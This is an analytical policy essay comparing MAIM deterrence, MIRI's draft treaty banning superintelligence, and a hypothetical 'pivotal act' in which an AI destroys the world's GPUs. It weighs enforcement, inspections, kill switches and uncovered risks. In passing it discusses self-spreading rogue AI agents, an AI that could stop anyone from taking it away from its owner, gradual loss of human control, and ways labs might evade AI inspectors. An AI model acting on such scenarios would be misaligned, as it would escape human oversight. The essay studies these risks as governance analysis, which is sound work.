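In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling leading American models on an industrial scale since late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The companies allegedly used millions of exchanges with the models (AFP, 2026, *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals*).

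If distillation on that scale works well, a cap on training compute is a much weaker barrier than it seems, as long as stronger models remain available to copy. But the accusation does not show how well distillation works below 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it regardless of its training data.

Under MAIM, a country that copies its rival is catching up, which makes a monopoly less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing a rival's model weights among the covert measures on their escalation ladder, and distillation is a milder way to get some of the same benefit. They would object if the small model had an expert virologist's skills and the firm published its weights, or if a terrorist group had trained it.

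If an AI burned every GPU, the firm could not train its model. If the AI spared single GPUs, the firm might still be able to, because one H100 could perform 10²² FLOP in about four months and the firm could use answers saved earlier. A pivotal act that deleted the strongest models would leave the chips intact but remove the original models.

### A hardened data centre

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify data centres. Until they do, a thick concrete roof does not automatically justify an attack, and rivals would have to decide what the roof was for. After Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026, a government might want such a roof just to keep its banks running in a war.

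The draft treaty limits what happens inside the building but has few limits on how strong its walls may be. Inspectors must have access to any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and the draft suggests that they should be able to reach it from an international airport within 12 hours. Members also promise not to deliberately hide things from each other's satellites. A bunker could satisfy these rules only if it were declared and inspectors had access to it.

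Scher and colleagues still want the option of disabling the site. One reason they give for gathering chips in known places is that other countries can disable them more easily if a member breaks the treaty. Hardening the site would make that more difficult, so negotiators might well add a rule on hardening. The draft also allows for technology that would let the Council switch chips off remotely, in which case hardening would matter less.

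A pivotal act that burned all GPUs would destroy even those in a bunker, provided the AI could reach them. An act that relied on bombing could fail at bunkered sites, whose owners had most feared an attack.

### A thousand chips outside the treaty

A country that has not signed a treaty is not normally bound by it. Article I of the draft nevertheless allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. Members may not normally sell chips to outsiders, so the country in this case must have smuggled its thousand chips, made them itself or bought them earlier. It could legally rent chips in a member country, where inspectors would see how it used them.

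Scher and colleagues say one reason to join is to be able to hold chips "without a protective response from other states", which implies that outsiders may face one. But for such a response, Article XII requires credible evidence that the country is working towards ASI. The treaty presumes that motive when someone trains a model above the limits, but not when they merely own chips. Members would therefore probably begin with sanctions, though they might not have long to act, because 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

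The nuclear precedent explains why the draft is so strict with outsiders. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think the world can tolerate a few countries outside the treaty having nuclear weapons, but not even one having ASI.

Under MAIM, the treatment of a thousand H100-equivalents depends mainly on which country has them. They amount to less than a thousandth of the capacity of the largest known data centre, far too little on their own for a credible bid for monopoly. A country on good terms with its suppliers could buy them under licence. A small pariah state could not, and if officials found the chips there, they could fine or prosecute the sellers and cut off further shipments.

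Enforcers would first have to find the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could find one with 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues' view seems more realistic, since that many chips use only about as much electricity as ten apartment blocks.

The GPU example would also apply to a state that has signed no treaty. Taken literally, it might miss some of the chips, because H100-equivalents can include Google's TPUs and other AI chips that are not GPUs, but anyone who carried out the act would surely cover those too. Under Aschenbrenner's gentler plan, the leading country might instead offer this state a share of AI's benefits if it gave up its own attempt.

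### The same activity with a different aim

Suppose the 10²⁶ FLOP model forecasts the weather. Rivals would have little reason to sabotage it under MAIM, but under the treaty its developer would still need an exemption, which the United States or China could veto. Now suppose a government trains an ordinary chatbot of the same size and announces that it will use the model to dominate the world. The treaty would forbid the chatbot regardless of the announcement, but under MAIM the announcement could make the chatbot a target. A pivotal act that burned all GPUs would stop both models.

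The treaty mostly limits inputs, so it will stop some harmless projects and may miss a dangerous one that needs few inputs, such as distilling a model. The benefit of limiting inputs is that a company can usually work out in advance whether its plans are legal. This is harder for research, because officials would have to judge whether a discovery was significant.

Under MAIM, a foreign government can leave the weather model alone, but only if it correctly judges what the model is for. Hardened walls and secret methods make that harder to judge, and both may have innocent explanations. A government that bombs a data centre by mistake cannot undo the attack, whereas an official who wrongly refuses a training run can reverse the decision the following month.

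Burning every GPU would remove the capacity to train large models for any purpose, so nobody would have to judge anyone's aims. A hospital that uses GPUs to analyse scans would lose them, just as AI companies would. It could not apply for an exemption beforehand, because whoever planned the act would be keeping it secret.

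## Which risks does each proposal leave uncovered?

All three proposals aim mainly at projects that nobody has finished yet. They do much less about models that companies have already released, or about people gradually coming to depend on AI because it is convenient. They also create problems, because whoever enforces a ban on superintelligence needs a lot of power, and a ban that stops dangerous AI will stop some useful AI too.

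In the table, MAIM means only the threats states make against each other, not the nonproliferation rules that accompany them. The pivotal act shuts down rival AI projects but does not affect other chips.

| Risk | MAIM | Draft treaty | Pivotal act against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of models already released | Not covered | Partly: it limits further training but not use | Not covered |
| AI research by existing models | Covered once fully autonomous | Banned, but inspectors could easily miss it | Covered for rivals, not for the actor's own AI |
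| New methods that need little computation | Barely covered | Covered only by the research ban | Barely covered |
| Gradual loss of control | Not covered | Partly: it slows the process | Not covered |
| Abuse of power by the enforcer | Partly: rivals can resist each other | Partly: the United States and China can block each other | Not covered |

### Misuse of models already released

Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Suppose its hackers broke into a cryptocurrency exchange by hijacking an AI tool the exchange used.

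None of the three proposals would prevent this. North Korea is the kind of small pariah state that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep away from AI chips, but chip controls would not affect an AI that the victim is already running. The treaty would let the exchange keep running it.

Attackers could also use released models to look for flaws in software. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI tools to let even novices automate this and attack many targets at once. Software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient. Power grids and water systems are more exposed, because their software can go unpatched for years when the systems have to keep running or its maker has gone out of business.

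Misuse is harder to prevent when a model's weights are published than when the model runs on a company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. Hendrycks and colleagues note that anyone can easily remove a published model's safeguards and train it further on virology papers. The treaty's limits would hardly restrict this training. Training DeepSeek-V3 on about 15 trillion tokens took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, the 10²² FLOP that the treaty would let anyone use without permission is enough to train the model on another 50 billion tokens, or about five million scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each.

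The proposed agreement not to release the weights of expert-level virologist models may come too late for some such models. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in March 2025 that some leading models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests, though making a weapon takes much more than doing well on a test.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low both under a global halt and in a world of sabotage threats. For a halt, this seems right about models that nobody has built yet but too optimistic about models that anyone can already download. For sabotage threats, the low rating depends on laboratories keeping out terrorists while staying open to foreign spies, which may be hard to arrange.

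A person could also release an AI agent with instructions to survive and spread. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an early attempt, ChaosGPT, as impotent, and leave this danger to nonproliferation. The treaty's training limits would not apply to an agent that copies itself between computers, because copying is not training. Barnett and Scher leave open how the world would shut such an agent down, but suggest looking at identity checks on customers and tools that detect AI-written text.

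The best protection against models that are already public is probably to make their misuse less harmful. Hendrycks and his co-authors think nonproliferation gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Scher and colleagues support this work but doubt it can be enough, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to carry out than to defend against.

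### AI research by existing models

The draft treaty's limits on training do not restrict what a finished model may work on. Its assumption that existing models could do little to advance ASI looks out of date now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues wrote that once someone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training. By their own reasoning, the draft needs such controls now or will very soon.

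Companies may also have unreleased models that are stronger than their released ones. Mowshowitz noted that the recent acceleration in AI progress is much easier to see when the data include unreleased models. If the treaty came into force tomorrow, its limits on training would not stop companies from running these models.

The limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters is also much looser for running a model than for training one. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 16 H100s at the speed the draft assumes could produce

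1.58 × 10¹⁶ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 79,000 tokens per second,

enough for nearly 1,600 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. Real clusters are a good deal slower, because the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. But even at a tenth of that speed, an unmonitored cluster could run a team of about 160 AI researchers who never sleep. They would have few chips left for experiments, which would hold them back. An outsider who wanted to use the strongest models would also have to steal the weights first.

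Developers can make a finished model more capable without further training, for example by letting it reason for longer. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of this in OpenAI's reasoning models and feared that it would weaken an agreement focused on training.

They warn that controls on inference would be more invasive. An inspector may be able to recognise a training run from its power use, but somebody has to look at what the model is working on to recognise AI research. The same chips may be handling private conversations or military plans. An AI inspector could read everything and report only violations, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for other inspections, though a laboratory could try to split its research into harmless-looking pieces. Governments could instead limit how fast chips run, which Article VII allows, but this would also slow ordinary chatbots.

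MAIM forbids AI research that runs without people, but such research is harder to detect when companies use unreleased models. Anyone can test a public model, whereas a foreign government has to spy to learn what a company uses internally. A company that withheld its strongest models because it thought them unsafe to release would look to Beijing much like one that was hiding forbidden research.

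A pivotal act could stop rivals' models from doing research, but whoever carried it out would still have their own AI, probably the best AI researcher in the world. Only their restraint would keep them from using it to build a more powerful one.

### New methods that need little computation

Scher and colleagues say their agreement would not be robust if someone succeeded with an approach other than deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models. They expect such approaches to need far less computation. Candidates include AI modelled on the brain and fast genetic algorithms, which improve programs through a process similar to natural selection.

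People learn from far less data than AI models do, which is a reason to think that training could take much less computation. A person hears and reads perhaps a billion words by adulthood, about a fifteen-thousandth of the number of tokens in DeepSeek-V3's training data. Training computation is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so if a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could learn as much from a billion tokens, training it would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is a fiftieth of what the treaty allows without permission, and a single H100 could do it in a little over two days. Nobody knows how to do this, and evolution may have given the human brain a head start that a new model would lack.

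The treaty's only defence against such a discovery would be its ban on research. A determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project, but a new approach might need only a few people, and they would not have to come from the top AI companies. Governments could not interview everyone who might find one, since Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that millions, perhaps tens of millions, have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

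Deterrence has the same weakness, with no research ban to compensate for it. Barnett and Scher point out that threats of sabotage work only if a state can see a rival's project and disrupt it before it produces a decisive advantage. Both are fairly easy while a leading project needs many thousands of chips. If it needed only a few dozen, spies might still learn about it from the scientists, but there would be no obvious building to attack, and the project could restart elsewhere from a backup. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections by AIs could help once AI development needs less computation, but the inspectors would still have to know which sites to inspect.

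Large data centres would remain important after such a discovery, because the country that made it would want to run as many copies of its AI as possible. A rival could threaten those data centres, so MAIM might still help prevent a monopoly. But MAIM would do little about loss of control if even a single copy was dangerous. Nonproliferation would also be less effective, because it relies on keeping large numbers of advanced chips away from terrorists.

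Destroying the world's GPUs, a proposed pivotal act, would not prevent dangerous AI if developers could build it on ordinary processors. The AI carrying out the act would then have to monitor nearly every computer on Earth.

### Gradual loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues assign each danger to one of the three parts of their strategy. Deterrence covers superweapons and runaway recursions, and nonproliferation covers terrorists and AI agents that someone has released. They put gradual loss of control under the third part, competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. This is an odd place for it, because they say competition causes the problem.

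As their main remedy, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose giving AIs duties like those a professional adviser owes a client. An AI would have to be loyal to its user, keep the user informed and get consent for important decisions. Other AIs would forecast the consequences so people understood what they were agreeing to. They also suggest giving every citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, to use or lease to others. People could then withhold computing power much as workers can withhold their labour.

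These measures might keep people better informed and give them some bargaining power, but none forbids handing decisions to an AI. A manager who approves everything an honest and loyal AI recommends would comply with all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this in the armed forces, where human oversight could become a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". Their rule that people must explicitly approve severe attacks is the closest they come to a red line for this risk.

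Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list gradual takeover as a separate catastrophic risk because it could happen even if every AI did what its users wanted. Competition could push people to rely on AIs more and more, until society no longer responded to human wishes. They also describe a related danger, in which rapid advances cause one disruption after another and leave institutions too weak to recover from the next.

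The draft treaty would slow all this down. General-purpose models would stop getting much better, which would limit how much people could sensibly hand over to them. Barnett and Scher list slower disruption of society as an advantage of a halt. But existing models can already do more than companies and governments use them for, and the draft's rules on training, chips and research would not stop them from handing over more. The British prime minister's proposed "Manchester Compact", which includes human oversight, comes closer to addressing this risk than any of the three proposals, though it would have to specify which decisions people must keep.

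Growing dependence on AI would also make each proposal harder to enforce. Treaty officials who could not verify what a data centre was doing would hesitate to shut it down if hospitals and banks relied on it. A state would hesitate to launch a missile strike for similar reasons, and its rival would know this. A pivotal act that burned all the GPUs would itself be a catastrophe, because it would shut down the services that relied on them.

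### Power in the enforcer's hands

Under the treaty, officials could interview researchers and track where they work, and the Council might be able to switch off chips remotely. Scher and colleagues think penalties for banned research may need to be severe. They suggest governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

The two vetoes provide some protection. The United States could not get the Council to cut off a French company's chips on a pretext if China objected. But the vetoes don't help when both countries want the same thing, such as keeping a third country from catching up. They also do little for scientists who fear their own government, as some in a dictatorship may. That government would carry out much of the monitoring at home, and the draft allows it to oversee foreign officials' interviews with its researchers to prevent misconduct.

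Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave a few people in control of ASI with little public oversight. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapons. Power may also become concentrated before anyone has ASI. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves, a small group of employees will have abilities that nobody else has.

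The comparison looks closer in Scher's earlier paper with Barnett, where they rated the risk of authoritarianism or some other lasting harmful outcome as medium both under a halt and if governments went on regulating AI lightly. Their scale has only three grades, so the two risks could still differ greatly, but the ratings do not show that they do. Control of ASI by a few people becomes a danger only if someone builds ASI and can control it, whereas a government could start misusing the treaty's powers in the first year and continue for decades.

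MAIM spreads power more widely, since any state able to sabotage a project can act without permission, and it needs no world body or register of researchers. But only a few countries have the necessary spies and hackers, and the rest would have no say over attacks that might cut off services they use. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks and collect information on the work of AI scientists. A government could use the same tools against a bank or a dissident, and no outside body would review what it did.

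MAIM also leaves governments free to use AI against their own citizens, for example through mass surveillance, because foreign rivals would have a reason for sabotage only if they felt threatened themselves.

Whoever carried out a pivotal act would answer to no one. An AI that could shut down every rival project could probably also stop anyone from taking it away from its owner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the misuse of an obedient AGI as a separate risk from losing control of one. Progress on alignment reduces the risk of losing control but can increase the risk of misuse, because it makes the AI a more reliable weapon. Barnett and Scher give a US National Project, the government version of a pivotal act, their highest rating for this kind of risk. They think that, of the ways to halt AI, an agreement that many countries enforce together is the least likely to end in authoritarian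 rule.

A private group would have no voters, courts or allies to restrain it if its intentions changed, even if they were better than a government's at the start.

### The cost of forbidding too much

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. People would still have existing models and specialised AI, such as tools for medical diagnosis, but would go without more capable general-purpose AI, from which many expect the largest benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against a race to AGI but accept that a well-aligned AGI could speed up economic growth, cure diseases and perhaps slow ageing. All else being equal, having these benefits sooner would be better.

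A rough calculation shows how much the size of the danger matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that ASI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, so that every year of delay cost 60 million lives. Scher and his co-authors often use a 10% chance of extinction as an example. With 8.3 billion people alive, that amounts to 830 million expected deaths. A halt that removed the whole risk would then be worth a delay of up to

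830 million / 60 million ≈ 14 years.

A thirty-year halt would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were at least 22%. MIRI's staff think it is much higher than that. Many others disagree, but they could still support a long halt if they also cared about the future generations that extinction would prevent, or if they expected much smaller benefits from ASI.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they would like AI developers to stay close to that limit. By the calculation above, removing a risk that small would justify a delay of less than four hours. Anyone who accepts Compton's limit for AI must therefore care a great deal about something the calculation leaves out, most likely future generations.

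A halt might also slow the alignment research needed to end it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument on behalf of those who favour a race. Researchers may need to study more capable AIs to learn how to align them, and those AIs could do some of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that developers may be unable to trust them with it. They call relying on them an irresponsible gamble. This objection to a halt was probably stronger in 2025, because a halt now would leave alignment researchers with much better AI assistants.

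MAIM gives up fewer of AI's benefits, at least while nobody carries out the threats, because companies can keep improving and selling their models. The main loss is the sudden progress that a recursion might bring, perhaps ten years' worth in one year. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the world will get those benefits later, from a slower recursion under international supervision. If a state did attack a large data centre, banks and other customers would also lose service.

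Burning all GPUs would cause the greatest loss, because people would lose the AI they already use as well as any future AI. A pivotal act that spared existing chips would avoid most of that loss, but people could still run every published model.

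## Can the proposals be combined, and how would each prohibition end?

MAIM and the draft treaty overlap a good deal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. The draft includes such a threat in its Protective Actions, which Scher and colleagues call a "deterrence regime" that is "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". A pivotal act is much harder to combine with either, because someone would first have to build the kind of AI that the other two are meant to prevent.

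### Sabotage inside the treaty

A Protective Action and a maiming attack can be the same operation, such as hacking a training run or bombing a data centre. Article XII leaves out MAIM's top rung because it lets a member attack only AI hardware and whatever directly enables AI development, not ports or armies. It also adds a stated purpose, a duty to stop and a later review. The attacker must publish a statement explaining the attack, but only "as soon as security permits". A member whose sabotage depended on secrecy could presumably stay silent for months, and until then the victim would know no more than it would under MAIM.

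The treaty would do more to change how other countries react. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified action. According to MIRI's guide, they must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop outsiders from building ASI. A country outside the treaty would therefore face a coalition instead of a single rival, which would make the threat easier to believe.

The main remaining disagreement is about where to put the red line. In MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis wanted to move it back to chip factories and large data centres, and the draft treaty he co-wrote seven months later limits both. States could adopt some of those red lines without a treaty, but not a limit of 16 chips, since nobody could find such small clusters without inspectors and sales records. MAIM would need most of the treaty's mechanisms if its red lines moved back far enough.

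### Do threats lead to inspections?

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states will be slow to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage provides one. A government that lets inspectors confirm that a data centre runs only chatbots is less likely to have it sabotaged. They also think a wary state would refuse to halt its own work unless it could detect and stop cheating by others, so some ability to sabotage has to exist before a halt.

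Iran is a partial test of whether an agreement is still possible after sabotage. In 2015, a few years after Stuxnet and while under UN sanctions, it accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from most of the sanctions. But the United States left the deal in 2018, under a new president, and air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites followed in 2025. Barnett and Scher write that a halt on AI would have to be stronger than the Iran deal to survive changes in domestic politics.

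Iraq is a less encouraging case. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons and other banned arms. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and in 1998 American and British aircraft bombed the country. Inspectors did not return for almost four years. American newspapers also reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's government.

Both countries were far weaker than the states putting pressure on them, whereas China and the United States could each refuse inspections and hit back. The Cold War is a closer parallel. The superpowers eventually let each other's inspectors in, but each knew that it could still retaliate from its submarines if the other cheated. Under MAIM, a state has no such reassurance, because a rival that cheated successfully might leave it defenceless.

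Sabotage could also make inspections harder to accept. If an inspector records the location of a data centre's cooling system, an attacker could use that record. Verification may require foreign sensors on power cables and network connections, and a government whose training run has just been sabotaged by hackers will wonder whether those sensors have another purpose. The government may also move its chips to more sites and hide some of them, which would make a later count less reliable. Barnett and Scher think early agreements against secrecy may be critical both for stable deterrence and for a later halt. They suggest a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

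Some American critics would not trust China to keep any agreement. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. According to the essay, American companies would mostly obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The essay compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear agreements. The argument is strong against a treaty that leaves each government to police its own companies, but weaker against one that puts foreign inspectors in the data centres. A reader who accepts the argument might prefer MAIM, which requires no promises from China, but would have little reason to hope that MAIM would lead to a treaty.

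Deterrence seems most likely to produce modest arrangements, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. A state that fears a mistaken attack benefits from these even if it trusts nobody. Letting inspectors into military data centres is a much bigger step, and repeated sabotage would probably delay it.

### Off-switches in each other's data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to supplement their own spying and sabotage by cooperating on verification and "joint off-switches". Scher and colleagues suggest nearly the same device as an optional addition to the treaty, under which the United States and China could install "mutual killswitches" in monitored data centres so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. Barnett and Scher ask what the "palatable and viable version" of countries putting bombs under each other's data centres would be.

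Such a switch could fix MAIM's problem with unreliable sabotage. In the earlier example, sabotage had to succeed about 91% of the time to deter a government that badly wanted a monopoly. Hacking probably cannot reach that rate, but a well-made switch might, at least for chips that have one, and without missile strikes.

The switch would also be a weapon in any other dispute. During a crisis over Taiwan, China could switch off American data centres that banks and hospitals depended on, and the United States could do the same to China. Each would have a reason to act first. Criminals might find a way to use the switch too.

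Scher and colleagues mention two alternatives. New chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several countries, so a country's new chips would stop working if it left the treaty. That avoids a single irreversible command, but one country could still stop everyone's new chips by withholding its approval. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Either superpower seems unlikely to agree to that for military computing.

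### Why a pivotal act fits with neither

Building an AI that could destroy the world's GPUs would almost certainly require forbidden training, banned research or both. Under MAIM, it would count as a bid for monopoly and invite sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast MAIM with this idea, noting that MAIM relies on capabilities states already have, such as cyberattacks.

A government might still want such an AI as insurance in case the treaty failed. If it prepared one openly, other members would have reason to leave and start their own. Preparing one secretly would break the treaty, and discovery would confirm the other members' fears. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a hidden project builds ASI against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. A half-finished insurance project would make abandoning the treaty more tempting.

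Preparations for a halt could also look to rivals like preparations for a race. Barnett and Scher note that export controls and better protection of model weights would help the United States do either. Gathering all American development into one national project might even make a halt easier, since the government would have fewer developers to stop. If the project's leaders decided their strategy was too dangerous, they could start designing the technology to enforce a halt. But China would see the chips being gathered long before it knew what those leaders would decide. An American government that wanted a halt would need to let foreign inspectors in early to be believed.

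The conflict disappears if the pivotal act does not need a powerful AI. Barnett and Scher suggest that researchers could use a long moratorium to explore ways of making people more intelligent, or of running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Yudkowsky counted similar projects as possibly pivotal, and the treaty would allow time for them.

### Paths that mix the proposals

Scher and colleagues outline six stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. After the joint declaration and chip tracking of the first stage, the United States and China would set up secure lines between senior officials. Each year they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose and the location and capacity of the data centres, but not the model weights. They would also announce major training runs in advance. These measures would also be useful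 under MAIM because they would reduce false alarms.

In the third stage, the two countries would test verification methods and negotiate limits. The treaty would take effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world would work on alignment, misuse and the concentration of power, and in the sixth it would build superintelligence safely. The stages have no dates. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force after it was signed, while according to one extrapolation, Anthropic's research will be close to full automation by the end of 2027. Gradual confidence-building is a sensible way to start, but it may take too long.

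Deterrence could also develop into a halt more directly. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development whenever the world decides to. They think a regime of sabotage threats would come to resemble an Off Switch if states became more transparent to each other and lengthened breakout times by dismantling data centres or chip factories. If some AIs could already automate research, states might also have to delete them and go back to weaker ones. Verifying the deletion would be difficult, since a copy of even a very large model fits on a few hard drives. At the current pace of automation, states may face this problem before they reach any agreement.

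The process could also reverse. Barnett and Scher expect that an agreement could deteriorate into mutual sabotage if one side caught the other cheating. Knowing this might discourage cheating, but each side would want to keep its sabotage tools ready in case the treaty failed. If the other side discovered them, that could cause the treaty to fail.

Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows much more AI development before a halt. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips, developers train models only in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

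An agreement must leave each country time to respond if the other secretly breaks out. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. That figure is less precise than it looks, but an intelligence recursion could produce such a lead worryingly fast. At ten times the normal pace, a recursion would add nine months to a cheater's lead every month, so the cheater could get 6.89 months ahead in about 23 days. Plan A would pause once AIs are as good as top human experts. Such AIs could presumably run a recursion, so cheating would already be very fast by then. The draft treaty is meant to stop development before that point.

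China would have even less time, because it starts behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, cheaper monitoring and faster responses would help. The paper also finds that both countries gain from mutual restraint, but that a race in which neither wants to stop first remains a stable outcome.

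States could also build deterrence into an international organisation that would hold most of the chips used for frontier AI in a few secure sites and develop AI there under agreed limits. Both the organisation and each member state would be able to halt the work. If one government tried to take over the project, the others could stop it, which addresses a weakness of the treaty's two-member Council. But a single frightened or obstructive member could also halt all the work. Countries such as France and Britain could start such a coalition, but it would control little of the world's frontier computing until the United States and China joined.

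### Who could end the treaty?

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and agreed that their methods would work on ASI. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but Scher and colleagues are not confident that it would be enough.

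The first two conditions are hard to meet during a halt. Researchers would build their record on models no more capable than the treaty allowed, and methods that work on those might fail on a much more intelligent model. Waiting longer would not entirely remove that doubt. The monitored project could partly address this by raising capabilities a little at a time and stopping if a method failed. But then the restrictions would have to loosen before the evidence was complete, and someone would have to decide how much doubt was acceptable.

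Formally, the United States and China would decide together whether to end the ban, as with any amendment, though all members could attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues think that requiring both countries to agree protects the limits from short-term pressure to weaken them. But either country could also prolong the ban after it had stopped being useful, perhaps because it expected to lose a renewed race or had come to like the surveillance powers. Together, they could lift the ban too soon, even if every other member objected. They might do this if both economies were struggling and both governments wanted to believe an optimistic group of researchers.

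A member could also leave with twelve months' notice. It would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions. A small country might comply, although sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The United States or China would be much harder to coerce. Their strongest reason to stay would be that if either left, the other would probably start racing immediately.

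### Who could end the standoff or a pivotal act?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want MAIM's standoff to last for decades. They hope that AI will make countries richer and more dependent on each other's trade, and that relations will improve enough for a slow, jointly supervised recursion. This would be much like the monitored project that would end MIRI's treaty. The two sides disagree more about how much AI development should come before superintelligence than about how it should arrive.

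Delaney summarises the hopeful version of MAIM as the United States and China slowly raising their capabilities together "under the continued threat" of sabotage. So the threat would outlast the prohibition, and either country could use it if the other sped up.

MAIM has no vote or review that could end the standoff. A state that feared the supervised recursion could keep everyone else waiting by threatening to sabotage it. Russia might do this simply because it would gain least. The standoff could also end without anyone deciding that ending it was safe. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might use up their methods of sabotage as their rivals learn to block them. Once the threats stopped working, the prohibition would end, whether or not anyone knew how to control a recursion.

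After a pivotal act, the halt is supposed to last until somebody solves alignment, but Yudkowsky does not specify in his example who would judge when that has happened. In practice, whoever controlled the AI would decide. They might prolong the halt to keep their power, or because they sincerely thought every proposed solution was flawed. They might also end it too early, for instance because they were ageing and wanted a superintelligence to cure them. Other scientists could object, but if the AI had burned all the GPUs, they would have few ways to test a proposed solution.
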